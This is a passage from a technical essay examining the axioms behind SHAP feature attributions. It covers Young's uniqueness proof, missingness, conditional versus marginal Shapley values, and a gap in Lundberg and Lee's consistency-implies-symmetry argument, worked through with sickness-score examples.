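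That leaves any players who belong to every term. A group that lacks even one of them earns nothing, so these players are interchangeable. By symmetry they get equal payoffs, and efficiency determines the sum of these payoffs because we already know what everyone else gets. The Shapley value is also symmetric and efficient, so it gives them the same amounts. Apart from the zero game, this is the only place where the general proof uses symmetry. If just one player belongs to every term, efficiency is enough to determine that player's payoff, as it was for fever in the reduced game.

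The general result has the same form as the one for two features. Each term is split equally among its members:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\lambda_T}{|T|}.$$

Young's paper assumes anonymity rather than symmetry, but van Batenburg proves that the two are equivalent for any strongly monotonic rule.

### Only marginal contributions matter

At the end of the paper, Young points out that the proof doesn't need all of strong monotonicity. It only requires that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same payoff in both, a condition now known as *marginality*. Marginality could therefore replace consistency in the SHAP theorem, provided symmetry is also assumed. The inequality in consistency would then follow from the theorem.

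Shapley's axioms imply marginality. If player $i$ has the same marginal contributions in $v$ and $w$, then $i$ is a null player in the difference $v-w$ and gets nothing there. By additivity, $i$'s payoffs in $v$ and $w$ must be equal. The converse does not hold. For example, the rule that gives each player its largest marginal contribution satisfies marginality but is not additive. This rule is also symmetric and strongly monotonic, and it gives null players nothing. But it is not efficient, because on the sickness score it gives 5 to each symptom, 10 in total, when there is only 2 to divide.

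Efficiency makes the rule linear. In the induction, each payoff comes from carrying a number over from another game, subtracting known payoffs from a total, or dividing the remainder equally. These operations are all linear, so the final payoff is a linear function of the game, although Young never assumed linearity.

This part of the result does not require symmetry. In 1999 Khmelnitskaya showed that, with at least three players, a rule must be additive if it is efficient, satisfies marginality, gives null players nothing, and is either monotonic or continuous. Many rules besides the Shapley value meet these conditions.

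### How many models does the proof need?

Each step of the proof moves to another game, where the rule must also satisfy the axioms, so the theorem depends on having enough models. If the changed sickness score were the only model, there would be no other model to compare it with under strong monotonicity, and any division of the total of 0 would satisfy all three axioms.

Because van Batenburg finds a model for every game, Young's theorem applies directly to SHAP. But the proof requires far fewer games. Its induction only deletes unanimity terms, so it works for any class of models that still contains each model after some of its terms are deleted. For example, if absent features take baseline values, sums of decision trees with at most two splits on any path give games with interactions between pairs of features but no larger ones. Deleting terms cannot create larger interactions, so the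 induction works for these models too.

The class can even be generated from a single game. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (Pintér, 2015) cites a 1989 result of this kind by Abraham Neyman. Neyman's class consists of the games one can build by restricting one game to subsets of its players, then adding and subtracting the restricted games. Those operations are enough to isolate the unanimity terms.

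Other classes do cause trouble. Young's 1982 paper considers only *superadditive* games, in which two separate groups never lose by joining forces. Deleting a term can take us outside this class. In an example from Pintér, single players earn nothing, the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} earn 3, 1 and 2, and all three players earn 3. This game is

$$v=3u_{12}+u_{13}+2u_{23}-3u_{123}.$$

We would delete $2u_{23}$ to find player 1's payoff. But in the remaining game, players 1 and 2 earn 3 together, while all three earn only 1, so the game is no longer superadditive.

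Young avoids the problem by writing the game as a symmetric game minus some unanimity games. In this example, the symmetric game $s$ gives 3 to each pair and 6 to all three players, and $v=s-2u_{13}-u_{23}$. Deleting a subtracted term adds a unanimity game, which cannot destroy superadditivity. For player 1, Young's method deletes the subtracted $u_{23}$, leaving $s-2u_{13}$, which has a total of 4. Player 2 has the same contributions in this game as in $s$, where everyone gets 2, so player 2 gets 2. Players 1 and 3 are interchangeable and share the other 2, so player 1 gets 1. The same method gives player 2 1.5 in $v$, which leaves 0.5 for player 3.

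Pintér's own proof uses chains of games instead of unanimity terms. Each step keeps one player's contributions fixed and changes the game so that this player becomes interchangeable with another. The steps are repeated with further players until everyone is interchangeable. In the example, player 2 makes the same contributions in a second game, where players 1 and 2 earn 3 together, the other pairs earn 2, and all three players earn 4. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable in this game. Player 3's contributions in it are the same as in a third game, where every pair earns 2 and all three players earn 3. All three are interchangeable in the third game, so each gets 1. Player 3 therefore gets 1 in the second game, players 1 and 2 split the remaining 3 equally, and player 2 gets 1.5 in the original game.

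If a class of games always contains the next link of such a chain, Young's axioms single out the Shapley value on it. Pintér shows that several classes meet this condition, including:

- *additive* games, which come from models without interactions, such as linear models with a fixed baseline;
- *monotone* games, in which adding a feature never lowers the output;
- *convex* games, in which a feature's contribution never shrinks as more features join the group, and *concave* games, in which it never grows.

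Superadditive games with four players do not meet Pintér's condition, but Young's method still works for them. No single method covers every class. *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation* (Csóka and Pintér, 2015) proves uniqueness for two more classes, totally balanced games and exact games, which arise when a bank divides the risk of a portfolio among its units.

Young's theorem fails on some classes of games. One is the class of *assignment games*, in which buyers and sellers trade in pairs and a group earns as much as its best set of trades. Van den Brink and Pintér (2012), in *On axiomatizations of the Shapley value for assignment games*, show that on this class other rules also satisfy several of the standard lists of axioms for the Shapley value, including Young's.

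A market with one buyer and two sellers shows how this can happen. Suppose a trade with the first seller would gain 10 and a trade with the second would gain 6. The Shapley value gives the sellers 3 and 1 and the buyer 6. Another rule gives each seller half the amount by which the gain from their trade exceeds the gain from the other seller's, or nothing if it doesn't, and gives the buyer the rest. The sellers then get 2 and 0 and the buyer gets 8. This rule satisfies all three of Young's axioms on markets of this shape. The games that would rule it out are not among these markets, because a buyer and two sellers can all be interchangeable only if nobody gains anything.

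### Classifiers that output 0 or 1

A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 can raise the same problem. Additivity is awkward for such games because the sum of two of them can take the value 2. *Characterization of the Shapley–Shubik power index without the efficiency axiom* (Einy and Haimanko, 2011) uses a version adapted to these games, called transfer. Young's axioms don't require adding games, but his proof still uses games with values other than 0 and 1. If a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two symptoms is present, the interaction term is −2, and no 0/1 classifier can produce a drop of 2. Other comparisons are enough to complete the proof with two features, but they may not be with three.

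In some 0/1 classifiers, adding a feature never turns a 1 into a 0. One of them flags a patient who has a positive swab, or both a fever and a cough. The Shapley value gives 2/3 of the credit to the swab and 1/6 to each symptom. Another rule matches the Shapley value on every three-feature classifier of this kind except those that require "A, or both B and C" or "A, and at least one of B and C", where it gives all the credit to A.

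This rule is efficient and symmetric. It is also strongly monotonic:

- Fever gets 0 in the swab example. It can contribute less only in a classifier where it contributes nothing at all, and there it gets 0 too.
- The swab gets 1. It can contribute more only in a classifier where it alone decides the output, and there it also gets 1.

So Young's axioms do not uniquely determine the Shapley value here, even though they do for monotone games in general. The games in Pintér's chains can take values other than 0 and 1.

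If we allow classifiers in which a feature can turn a 1 into a 0, we get the comparisons this example was missing. Let $q$ be fever's credit in the swab example. By symmetry cough also gets $q$, which leaves $1-2q$ for the swab. Now change the classifier so that it flags patients with a positive swab unless they have both symptoms. The swab's marginal contributions are the same as before, so it still gets $1-2q$. But the output for a patient with all three features is now 0, so the credits must sum to 0 and each symptom gets $q-\tfrac12$.

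In this second classifier, cough's only non-zero contribution is −1, when it joins the swab and fever. It makes the same contributions in a third classifier, which flags patients with a positive swab and a fever but no cough, so it gets $q-\tfrac12$ there as well. The swab and fever each contribute only when joining the other alone, and each gets $q$. (To see this, compare with a classifier that requires a fever and at least one of the other two features, in which the swab and cough are interchangeable.) The output for all three features is 0, so

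$$q+q+\left(q-\tfrac12\right)=0,$$

and $q=\tfrac16$, the Shapley value.

Whether the axioms determine the credit for a 0/1 classifier can therefore depend on which other classifiers the attribution rule has to cover. For such a classifier, $f_x(S)$ is always 0 or 1 if the analyst replaces absent features with a fixed baseline, but it is usually a fraction if the analyst averages over replacement values.

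## Does missingness do the work of the null-player axiom?

Young's proof that null players receive zero requires symmetry. Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry and added missingness, which also assigns zero to some features. Missingness does not make up for the loss of symmetry, because the features it applies to are not the null players.

### Absent, null and ignored features

There are three ways for a feature not to matter, and it helps to have a separate name for each:

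- A feature is *absent* if its entry in $x'$ is 0, for instance because the thermometer failed and nobody knows the patient's temperature.
- A feature is a *null player* if adding it never changes $f_x$, whichever other features are present. This depends on the input $x$ and the mapping $h_x$ as well as on the model.
- A feature is *ignored* if the model's output never depends on it, whatever the input.

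Missingness applies only to features absent from the input, so it does not cover features that are present but that the model ignores, as the null-player axiom does. Readers of explanations probably care most about these ignored features, since they want to know what the model uses.

A feature can be a null player even if the model uses it. The already black image patch in the earlier example is a null player for that image, but the classifier may rely on the same patch in other images. A feature that the model ignores can also fail to be a null player, as a later example shows.

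The names "missingness" and "null player" are easy to mix up. The online textbook chapter *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations* lists "Dummy (missingness)" as a single axiom that gives zero credit to features with no marginal effect, but this is the null-player axiom, not Property 2.

### How little missingness does

Missingness never applies in the usual case, where $x'$ is all ones. In the *SHAP* chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar reports that Lundberg calls missingness a "minor book-keeping property".

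If $x'$ contains a zero, the local accuracy equation multiplies that feature's attribution by zero. One could therefore give the present features their Shapley values, give every absent feature an attribution of 7, and still satisfy local accuracy. Consistency would also hold, since an absent feature gets 7 in every model. Without missingness, then, the attributions would not be unique, even with symmetry for the present features, but only the absent features' attributions could vary, and these don't affect the sum.

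Fisher leaves missingness out of his restatement of the theorem for this reason. He treats the absent features as permanently blank, which turns $f$ into a smaller model of only the present features. Explaining this smaller model is the same problem with a simplified input of all ones.

Missingness constrains attributions more in van Batenburg's version, because he writes local accuracy as $\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i=f(x)$, without the factors $x'_i$, so an absent feature's attribution counts towards the total. For example, a patient with a fever and no cough might have a sickness score of 5. Without missingness, which forces cough's attribution to be 0 here, a rule could give cough 3 in every model and subtract 3 from fever's Shapley value, leaving fever with 2 for this patient.

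Molnar writes that in practice missingness is relevant only to constant features. If a feature has the same value throughout the data, replacing it with a value from the data changes nothing, so it is a null player. It gets zero attribution under symmetry whether its entry in $x'$ is 0 or 1, but without symmetry, missingness guarantees this only if the entry is set to 0.

### Credit for eye colour

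Suppose the input to the sickness score also includes the patient's eye colour, which the model ignores. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 for fever, 1 for cough and 0 for eye colour. Now take the rule that always starts from the Shapley values and adds a fixed set of offsets that sum to zero:

| Feature | Shapley value | Offset | New attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| fever | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
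| cough | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| eye colour | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| total | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Eye colour now gets more credit than either symptom, yet the rule has all three properties:

- Local accuracy holds because the offsets cancel in the total. The constant is still $f_x(\varnothing)=0$, so this does not exploit the loophole in the preprint.
- Missingness holds because nothing is absent. For an input with absent features, the rule can put offsets on the present ones only.
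- Consistency holds because a feature gets the same offset in every model. If its Shapley value does not fall, neither does its new attribution.

The offsets can be arbitrarily large, so the three properties put no limit on the credit that an ignored feature can receive. The asymmetry isn't visible in this one explanation, because the two interchangeable symptoms get equal credit. It is visible in a model that outputs 0 for everyone, where all three features are interchangeable but eye colour gets 1 and the symptoms get −0.5 each.

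Symmetry excludes the offsets by requiring equal attributions in that model, and since these must sum to zero, each is zero. Young derives the null-player property from this result. Adding the null-player axiom would also exclude the offsets, but it would still allow other rules, including fixed-order attribution, which gives each feature its marginal contribution in one chosen order.

Molnar's chapter repeats a claim from Lundberg and Lee's supplement that consistency implies linearity, the null-player property and symmetry. The offsets are a counterexample to all three implications. Linearity fails because adding the attributions for two models counts each offset twice, while the attributions for the combined model include it once.

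### When missingness has content

Under Lundberg and Lee's mapping for text, a word that does not occur in an email has a count of zero whether its entry is 1 or 0. The word is therefore a null player in every model, so its Shapley value over the whole vocabulary is zero with or without missingness. A spam filter might well give an email a lower spam score because it lacks the word "lottery", but no attribution based on this $f_x$ can reflect that.

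Missingness matters more when switching on an absent feature would change the output. The patient has a 1 for fever and a 0 for cough. If the mapping can add the cough, doing so raises the score from 0 to 5 without a fever and lowers it from 5 to 2 with one. Cough is therefore not a null player, but missingness still sets its attribution to zero.

Someone could also treat "no cough" as a known fact about the patient and give it a 1. This is how Fisher's COVID-19 example works, where the absence of a cough gets about −0.033. To see the effect on the sickness score, suppose that the four combinations of symptoms are equally common and that $f_x(S)$ is the average score given the facts in $S$:

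| Known facts | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| fever | 3.5 |
| no cough | 2.5 |
| fever and no cough | 5 |

The fever's Shapley value is now $\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(2.5)=1.5$, and the lack of a cough gets $\tfrac12(-0.5)+\tfrac12(1.5)=0.5$. The patient and the model are the same as before. The lack of a cough can get credit only if the analyst codes it as a present feature with the value "no" rather than as an absent feature.

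Sarpong and Commey define missingness differently in their 2026 survey. They use $x'$ for a baseline input, not for a vector of zeros and ones, and require $\phi_i=0$ whenever a feature's value equals its baseline value ($x_i=x'_i$). They list two further axioms, one giving zero credit to null players and the other giving zero credit to ignored features.

This version of missingness gives zero to a feature that equals its baseline value. If absent features are set to their baseline values, it is a special case of the null-player axiom, because replacing a value with an equal one doesn't change the output. It can conflict with local accuracy if the analyst instead averages the model's output over the data for absent features and uses the mean as the baseline. For example, suppose the model is $f(x)=x^2$ and its single feature is equally often −1, 0 and 1. At $x=0$ the feature equals its mean,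 so it should get zero. But the output is 0 and the average output is 2/3, so local accuracy requires the feature to get −2/3.

The uniqueness theorem still fails under the new version, because a rule can add offsets to the attributions of features that differ from their baselines, including any that the model ignores.

### The miscounted weights

Absent features also expose the error in Lundberg and Lee's formula for the Shapley value. The formula, as printed, amounts to

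$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S)-f_x(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr],$$

where $P$ is the set of present features. Van Batenburg tests it on a model with three features and $x'=(1,1,0)$. The output $f_x(S)$ is 0 for the empty subset, 2 for $\{1,2\}$ and 1 for every other subset. The output to explain is therefore 2, and the constant is 0.

For feature 1, only two subsets give a non-zero difference. Adding feature 1 to the empty subset raises the output from 0 to 1, and the printed weight is $1!\,1!/3!=1/6$. Adding it to feature 2 raises the output from 1 to 2, with weight $2!\,0!/3!=1/3$. Features 1 and 2 therefore each get $1/6+1/3=1/2$, and feature 3 gets 0, so the attributions sum to 1 instead of 2.

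With the correct weights for two present features, 1/2 and 1/2, each feature gets 1 and the total is correct. Correcting the index error but keeping $M=3$ would not help, because it only swaps the weights 1/6 and 1/3. These weights come from the orders of all three features. In half of those orders, feature 3 comes before feature 1, and the formula omits these because it uses only subsets of the present features.

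In general, if $k$ of the $M$ features are present, the weights sum to $1/(M-k+1)$ once the index is corrected. For a linear text model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word in an email containing 100 of them would get 1/9,901 of the credit it should. Summing over subsets of the whole vocabulary would fix this, since the absent words are null players. It would not fix van Batenburg's example, where the attributions would add up to $f_x(\{1,2,3\})=1$, the output for a different input.

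When every feature is present, $M=k$ and the only problem is the index. The printed formula then includes the factorial of −1, which is undefined, so nobody could have computed attributions from it.

### An ignored feature that is not a null player

The axioms of Shapley and Young concern the game, so they guarantee zero attribution for a feature the model ignores only if that feature is a null player in the game. Whether it is one depends on how $f_x$ handles absent features.

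Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a simple case. The model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. Both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), the two usual ways of averaging over absent features give:

| Features present | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
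| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Once we know that $x_2=1$, we also know that $x_1=1$, so the conditional average rises to 1. The marginal average doesn't account for the link between the two features, so it stays the same when we learn $x_2$.

In the conditional game the features are interchangeable, so each gets 0.25. In the marginal game $x_2$ is a null player, so $x_1$ gets the whole 0.5. Janzing and colleagues point out that the conditional result does not violate the null-player axiom, because $x_2$ affects the set function even though it does not affect the model.

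Replacing the Shapley value with another consistent rule would not solve the problem, because with these conditional averages no such rule can satisfy local accuracy and also give every ignored feature zero. A second model that returns $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$ has exactly the same conditional game for the input (1, 1), so a consistent rule must give both models the same attributions. If ignored features always got zero, $x_2$ would get zero in the first model and $x_1$ would get zero in the second, so both features would get zero in both models. But local accuracy requires the attributions to total 0.5.

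### The many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argued more broadly that each choice of $f_x$ gives a different Shapley value, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". They compared conditional averages, a fixed baseline, and an average over baselines drawn from a distribution, which is the marginal average if that distribution is the data.

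They tested conditional averages on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. Their linear model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional averages still gave the other seven features non-zero attributions, whereas a fixed baseline gave them zero.

The conditional averages were also very sensitive to noise. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated them by averaging over the patients who matched the one being explained on every feature in $S$. If each of her values is unique in the data, knowing any one of them leaves only her own record. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit, so the Shapley values are equal for all ten features. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data has this effect. Matching patients whose values are close rather than identical helps, but the attributions then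 depend on the threshold for closeness.

The noise result is a problem with this way of estimating conditional averages, and a smoother estimate of the distribution could avoid it. Better estimation cannot change the result for the copied feature, because the conditional averages there are already exact.

Conditional Shapley values are linear in the model as long as the players and the data stay the same, because conditional averages are linear in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi claim that linearity fails, but their example changes the players between models. In it, $y$ gets an attribution of 22.5 in the model $y^2$, where it is the only player, and 0 in the model $x$, but 13.25 in the combined model $x+y^2$. If both features are players in all three models, $y$ gets 11.25 in $y^2$ and 2 in $x$, which add up to 13.25.

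Their objection about symmetry is weaker still. In one example, the model is $x+y$ and the features are independent. The feature $x$ is 2 in 90% of cases, $y$ is 2 in 10%, and both are otherwise 1. When both are 2, $x$ gets an attribution of 0.1 and $y$ gets 0.9, although the model is symmetric in them. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is sensible, because $y$ is much further from its average and so does more to explain why the output is unusual. The game isn't symmetric in the two features, so the symmetry axiom doesn't apply.

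The difference between the model and the game also affects consistency. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a version of strong monotonicity based on the slope of the model, and note that averaging can violate it even when features are independent. Suppose a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often. One model outputs 0, 1 and 1 for these values, and another outputs 0, 1 and 2. The second model responds to the feature at least as strongly everywhere, but its attribution at the value 1 is 0, compared with 1/3 for the first model, because its average output is 1 rather than 2/3. Property 3 still holds, since the feature's marginal contribution in the game is lower by the same amount.

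Calling the theorem "meaningless" seems too strong. Lundberg and Lee stated it for a given $h_x$, and Sundararajan and Najmi accept that the axioms hold for any choice of set function. Their better point is that the axioms have a natural meaning for the model but often have none for a game built from conditional averages. If so, the axioms can justify how the Shapley value averages marginal contributions without justifying the contributions themselves.

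Sundararajan and Najmi addressed this by stating the axioms for the model itself. They show that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only attributions that satisfy linearity, symmetry, zero credit for ignored features and two further conditions. One is that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its attribution. The other is that if the model's output never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature's value must not lower its attribution.

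Replacing that last condition with proportionality singles out a different method, *integrated gradients*, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For the model $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with a baseline of zero and an input of (5, 1), proportionality requires credit in the ratio 5 to 1. Integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

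Neither theorem specifies the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. When explaining a loan refusal, for example, the baseline could be given the same age as the applicant. Age would then get no credit, and the explanation would cover only things the applicant can change. They admit that choosing a baseline is extra work and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

### Conditional or marginal?

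Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal average on causal grounds. They distinguish a feature of the real person from the number someone enters into the program. To find out what the program does with $x_2$, one can set that input by hand and let the others vary as usual, which gives the marginal average. On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define $f_x$ as the conditional average, but their approximation treats features as independent and therefore computes the marginal average, which is the right one.

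*shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing conditional averages, favours them because marginal averages require the model's output for implausible combinations of features that never came up in training. In the copied-feature example, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ give identical outputs on all the data, where the two features are always equal. They differ only at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. Marginal Shapley values depend on the outputs at those points, so for the input (1, 1) they are (0.5, 0) for the first model, (0, 0.5) for the second and (0.25, 0.25) for the third. Conditional averages give (0.25, 0.25) for all three.

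So marginal attributions can depend on how a model behaves on inputs that will never occur in practice, and conditional attributions can give credit to features the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor who sees a protected characteristic get credit will wrongly conclude that the model uses it. The opposite mistake is possible with marginal averages, which give the characteristic zero even if the model relies on a perfect copy of it. The marginal average is the better choice for checking which inputs a program reads, but it is a poor guide to what information those inputs carry.

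Practice is divided between the conditional and marginal versions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard in Shapley-based explanation. But according to Molnar, the widely used `shap` package has switched its method for trees from something close to conditional averages to marginal ones.

Another option, proposed in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), is to account for how changing one feature would change the others in the real world. The copied feature's credit then depends on the direction of causation. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 1 also sets $x_1$ to 1, and the two share the credit, but if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ doesn't change $x_1$, and $x_1$ keeps all the credit. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) argues that the set functions of Janzing and colleagues and of Sundararajan and Najmi have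 critical limitations of their own, and proposes corrected scores.

Even if we agreed on how to treat absent features, we would still have to choose which output to explain. A credit model can report the probability of default, the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment), or a plain accept or reject. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the attributions for these outputs can differ in which feature matters most and even in whether a feature's contribution is positive or negative. Each output is a different function $f$, so the theorem applies to each one separately and does not require their attributions to agree.

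## Does consistency imply symmetry?

An attribution rule can satisfy consistency, local accuracy and missingness and still give different credit to two features that play the same part in the model. The offsets that gave credit to eye colour already showed this, but nobody would want to use them. Fixed-order attribution, which adds features in just one order, is a more natural example.

Lundberg and Lee assumed symmetry in their 2016 workshop paper, where they warned that breaking any of their axioms would lead to "potentially confusing behavior". By 2017 they thought they could derive symmetry from consistency. That would have strengthened their theorem, because a uniqueness result with fewer conditions rules out more alternatives.

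"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" calls symmetry redundant "in this setting", but applying the axioms to model predictions cannot make it redundant. When every feature is present, missingness has no effect, and the other two properties are Young's efficiency and strong monotonicity. As long as $h_x$ maps different simplified inputs to different real inputs, every game also comes from some model. Symmetry could therefore be redundant for models only if it were also redundant for games, and Young's theorem needs it.

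### The swap in the supplement

Van Batenburg and Fisher both trace the mistake to the step that leads to Equation 9 in the supplement. According to van Batenburg, Lundberg and Lee claim that swapping features $i$ and $j$ gives the result, but the swap only works if symmetry already holds. Fisher says the same step assumes anonymity without stating it.

A rough version of such an argument starts by supposing that fever and cough are interchangeable in a model $f$, as they are in the sickness score.

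1. Let $f'$ be the model in which the two symptoms have exchanged roles, so that fever alone now gives what cough alone used to give, and vice versa.
2. Because the symptoms are interchangeable, $f'_x$ is the same function as $f_x$. Consistency, applied in both directions, gives $\phi_{\text{fever}}(f',x)=\phi_{\text{fever}}(f,x)$.
3. Fever now has cough's old role, so $\phi_{\text{fever}}(f',x)=\phi_{\text{cough}}(f,x)$.
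4. Therefore $\phi_{\text{fever}}(f,x)=\phi_{\text{cough}}(f,x)$.

The third step does not follow from consistency, because Property 3 only compares attributions of the same feature in different models. Getting from fever's attribution in $f'$ to cough's attribution in $f$ requires assuming that a feature's credit depends only on its role in the model, not on which feature it is. This assumption, called anonymity, already implies symmetry.

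The third step assumes, without proof, that exchanging the roles of features $i$ and $j$ in the model also exchanges their attributions. This mistake is easy to make because it resembles the common and valid step of exchanging the labels $i$ and $j$ in a result already proved for any two features.

### Adding fever first

The rule that always adds fever before cough violates symmetry. For the patient with both symptoms, fever raises the sickness score from 0 to 5, and cough then lowers it from 5 to 2, so fever gets 5 and cough gets −3. These credits sum to 2, as local accuracy requires, and missingness doesn't apply because neither symptom is absent. But the two symptoms are interchangeable, so symmetry requires their credits to be equal.

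To check consistency, we have to apply the same rule to other models. The table adds the two variants of the score used earlier, and a third in which fever and cough have exchanged roles:

| Model | Fever only | Cough only | Both | Fever's credit | Cough's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickness score | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Revised score | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Changed score | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
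| Changed score, roles exchanged | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

When we move from the sickness score to the revised score, no marginal contribution or credit falls for either symptom. When we move from the sickness score to the changed score, fever's marginal contributions stay at 5 and −3, and its credit stays at 5. Cough's two marginal contributions and its credit each fall by 2.

The last two rows show where the swap fails. Under anonymity, fever's credit in the last row would have to equal cough's credit in the row above, which is −5, but fever's credit is 3. This does not violate consistency, because fever's contributions have fallen from 5 and −3 to 3 and −5, and its credit has fallen from 5 to 3.

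The same idea works for any number of features. List the present features in some order $p_1,\dots,p_k$, and let $P_j$ be the set of the first $j$ of them, with $P_0=\varnothing$. The fixed-order attribution is

$$\psi_{p_j}(f,x)=f_x(P_j)-f_x(P_{j-1}),$$

and absent features get zero.

- *Local accuracy* holds because the credits are successive steps from $f_x(\varnothing)$ to $f_x(P_k)$, and $P_k$ contains every present feature. They therefore sum to $f(x)-f_x(\varnothing)$.
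- *Missingness* holds by definition.
- *Consistency* holds because each credit is itself one of the marginal contributions that Property 3 compares. If $\Delta'_{p_j}(S)\ge\Delta_{p_j}(S)$ for every $S$, then in particular this is true for $S=P_{j-1}$, and there it is exactly the inequality between the two credits.
- *Symmetry* fails whenever at least two features are present. Consider a model that outputs 1 if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both switched on, and 0 otherwise. The two features are interchangeable, but $p_1$ gets 0 and $p_2$ gets 1.

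The order must be the same for every model. The Saabas method violates consistency because its order changes with the tree. But the order can differ between inputs, because Property 3 compares attributions only for the same $x$. For example, a rule could add fever first for one patient and cough first for another.

Van Batenburg proves the same result by removing features one at a time instead of adding them. In his example, the output is 0 with no features, 1 with either feature alone and 3 with both. Removing feature 1 lowers the output from 3 to 1, so feature 1 gets a value of 2. Removing feature 2 then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so feature 2 gets a value of 1. Adding feature 2 first and then feature 1 gives the same values. The two features are interchangeable but receive different values, whereas their Shapley values are both 1.5.

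Fixed-order attribution also assigns null players zero credit, since their marginal contributions are all zero. It is additive because each credit is a difference between two outputs. It therefore satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except symmetry.

The rule can differ from the Shapley value even when no two features are interchangeable. In Fisher's COVID-19 example, suppose the analyst always learns about the cough first, then the fever, then the swab:

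| Fact | Fixed order | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| No cough | −0.05 | −0.033 |
| Fever | 0.10 | 0.072 |
| Positive swab | 0.83 | 0.842 |

Both columns sum to 0.88, apart from rounding. No two of these facts are interchangeable, so symmetry does not directly constrain their credits. It affects them only through the other games that Young's proof uses to reach this one.

If a model has no interactions, every order of adding features gives the same credits. In a linear model with a fixed baseline, for example, a feature adds the same amount wherever it comes in the order. The order only determines which features get the credit for interactions, and this is also where Young's proof needs symmetry.

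### The step it blocks

Young's two-feature proof reduces the sickness score to a pure interaction game with a total of −8. Symmetry splits this total equally, but adding fever first gives all of it to cough:

| Game | Total | Shapley values (fever, cough) | Fever first (fever, cough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction | −8 | −4, −4 | 0, −8 |
| Reduced game | −3 | 1, −4 | 5, −8 |
| Sickness score | 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −3 |

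Every other step of the proof uses only strong monotonicity and efficiency, so it works for both rules.

If fever gets $s$ in the pure interaction game, the same steps show that fever gets $5+s$ in the sickness score and cough gets $-3-s$. Without symmetry, the proof doesn't determine $s$. Symmetry gives $s=-4$, while adding fever first gives $s=0$.

### Perhaps names were never meant to matter

The most charitable reading of Lundberg and Lee is that they took anonymity for granted. There is a good case for doing so, since the columns of a dataset can usually be listed in any order. Reordering them should not change an explanation, so a rule that always started with the leftmost column would be hard to defend.

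But anonymity also excludes rules that depend on what the features are. For example, a hospital might put fever before cough because its nurses always take a patient's temperature first. This rule doesn't depend on the order of the columns, but it violates anonymity because it treats fever and cough differently even when they have the same effect on the model.

Fisher argues that it is easier to justify equal treatment in game theory than in prediction. If one employee costs more to recruit than another, the company can subtract the cost from the profit before dividing it, so there is little reason to care who joined first. But nobody can subtract the price of a medical test from the probability of an infection, because the two are in different units. The cost of a test often affects when doctors order it, so the order of measurement can contain information that is missing from the model's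 output.

If we assume anonymity and apply it only to the present features, the uniqueness claim in Theorem 1 becomes true. Anonymity rules out the fixed orders and the offsets, because both depend on which feature is which.

Granting anonymity doesn't make symmetry redundant, however. The two conditions are equivalent for consistent rules, so the hidden assumption amounts to symmetry itself.

The sickness scores show why symmetry is enough. Suppose a rule satisfies consistency and symmetry:

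- Fever makes the same contributions, 5 and −3, in the changed score and in the original sickness score. By consistency, it gets the same credit in both.
- In the original score, cough is interchangeable with fever. By symmetry, it gets this credit too.
- When the roles in the changed score are exchanged, cough again contributes 5 and −3. By consistency, it gets the same credit there as in the original score.

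So cough's credit after the exchange equals fever's credit before it, as anonymity requires. The original score links the other two, and a model that does this always exists if the rule covers enough models. If fever contributes $a$ on its own and $b$ after cough, the linking model outputs 0 with neither symptom, $a$ with either one and $a+b$ with both. With more features, one can build a similar model for any pair.

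The charitable reading also leaves a problem with Lundberg and Lee's conclusion that rival methods must violate local accuracy or consistency. If anonymity is an assumption, a method could instead violate anonymity by treating features differently. Showing that a method's attributions differ from Shapley values therefore doesn't show that the method is inconsistent.

### Symmetry among the present features

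Van Batenburg repairs the theorem by adding symmetry openly. As before, $P$ is the set of features present in $x'$. He assumes that $h_x(x')=x$ and that $h_x$ maps different simplified inputs to different real inputs. He then proves that exactly one attribution rule satisfies local accuracy (with $\phi_0=f_x(\varnothing)$), missingness and the following two conditions:

- *Restricted symmetry*: for $i$ and $j$ in $P$, if $f_x(S\cup\{i\})=f_x(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S\subseteq P\setminus\{i,j\}$, then $\phi_i(f,x)=\phi_j(f,x)$.
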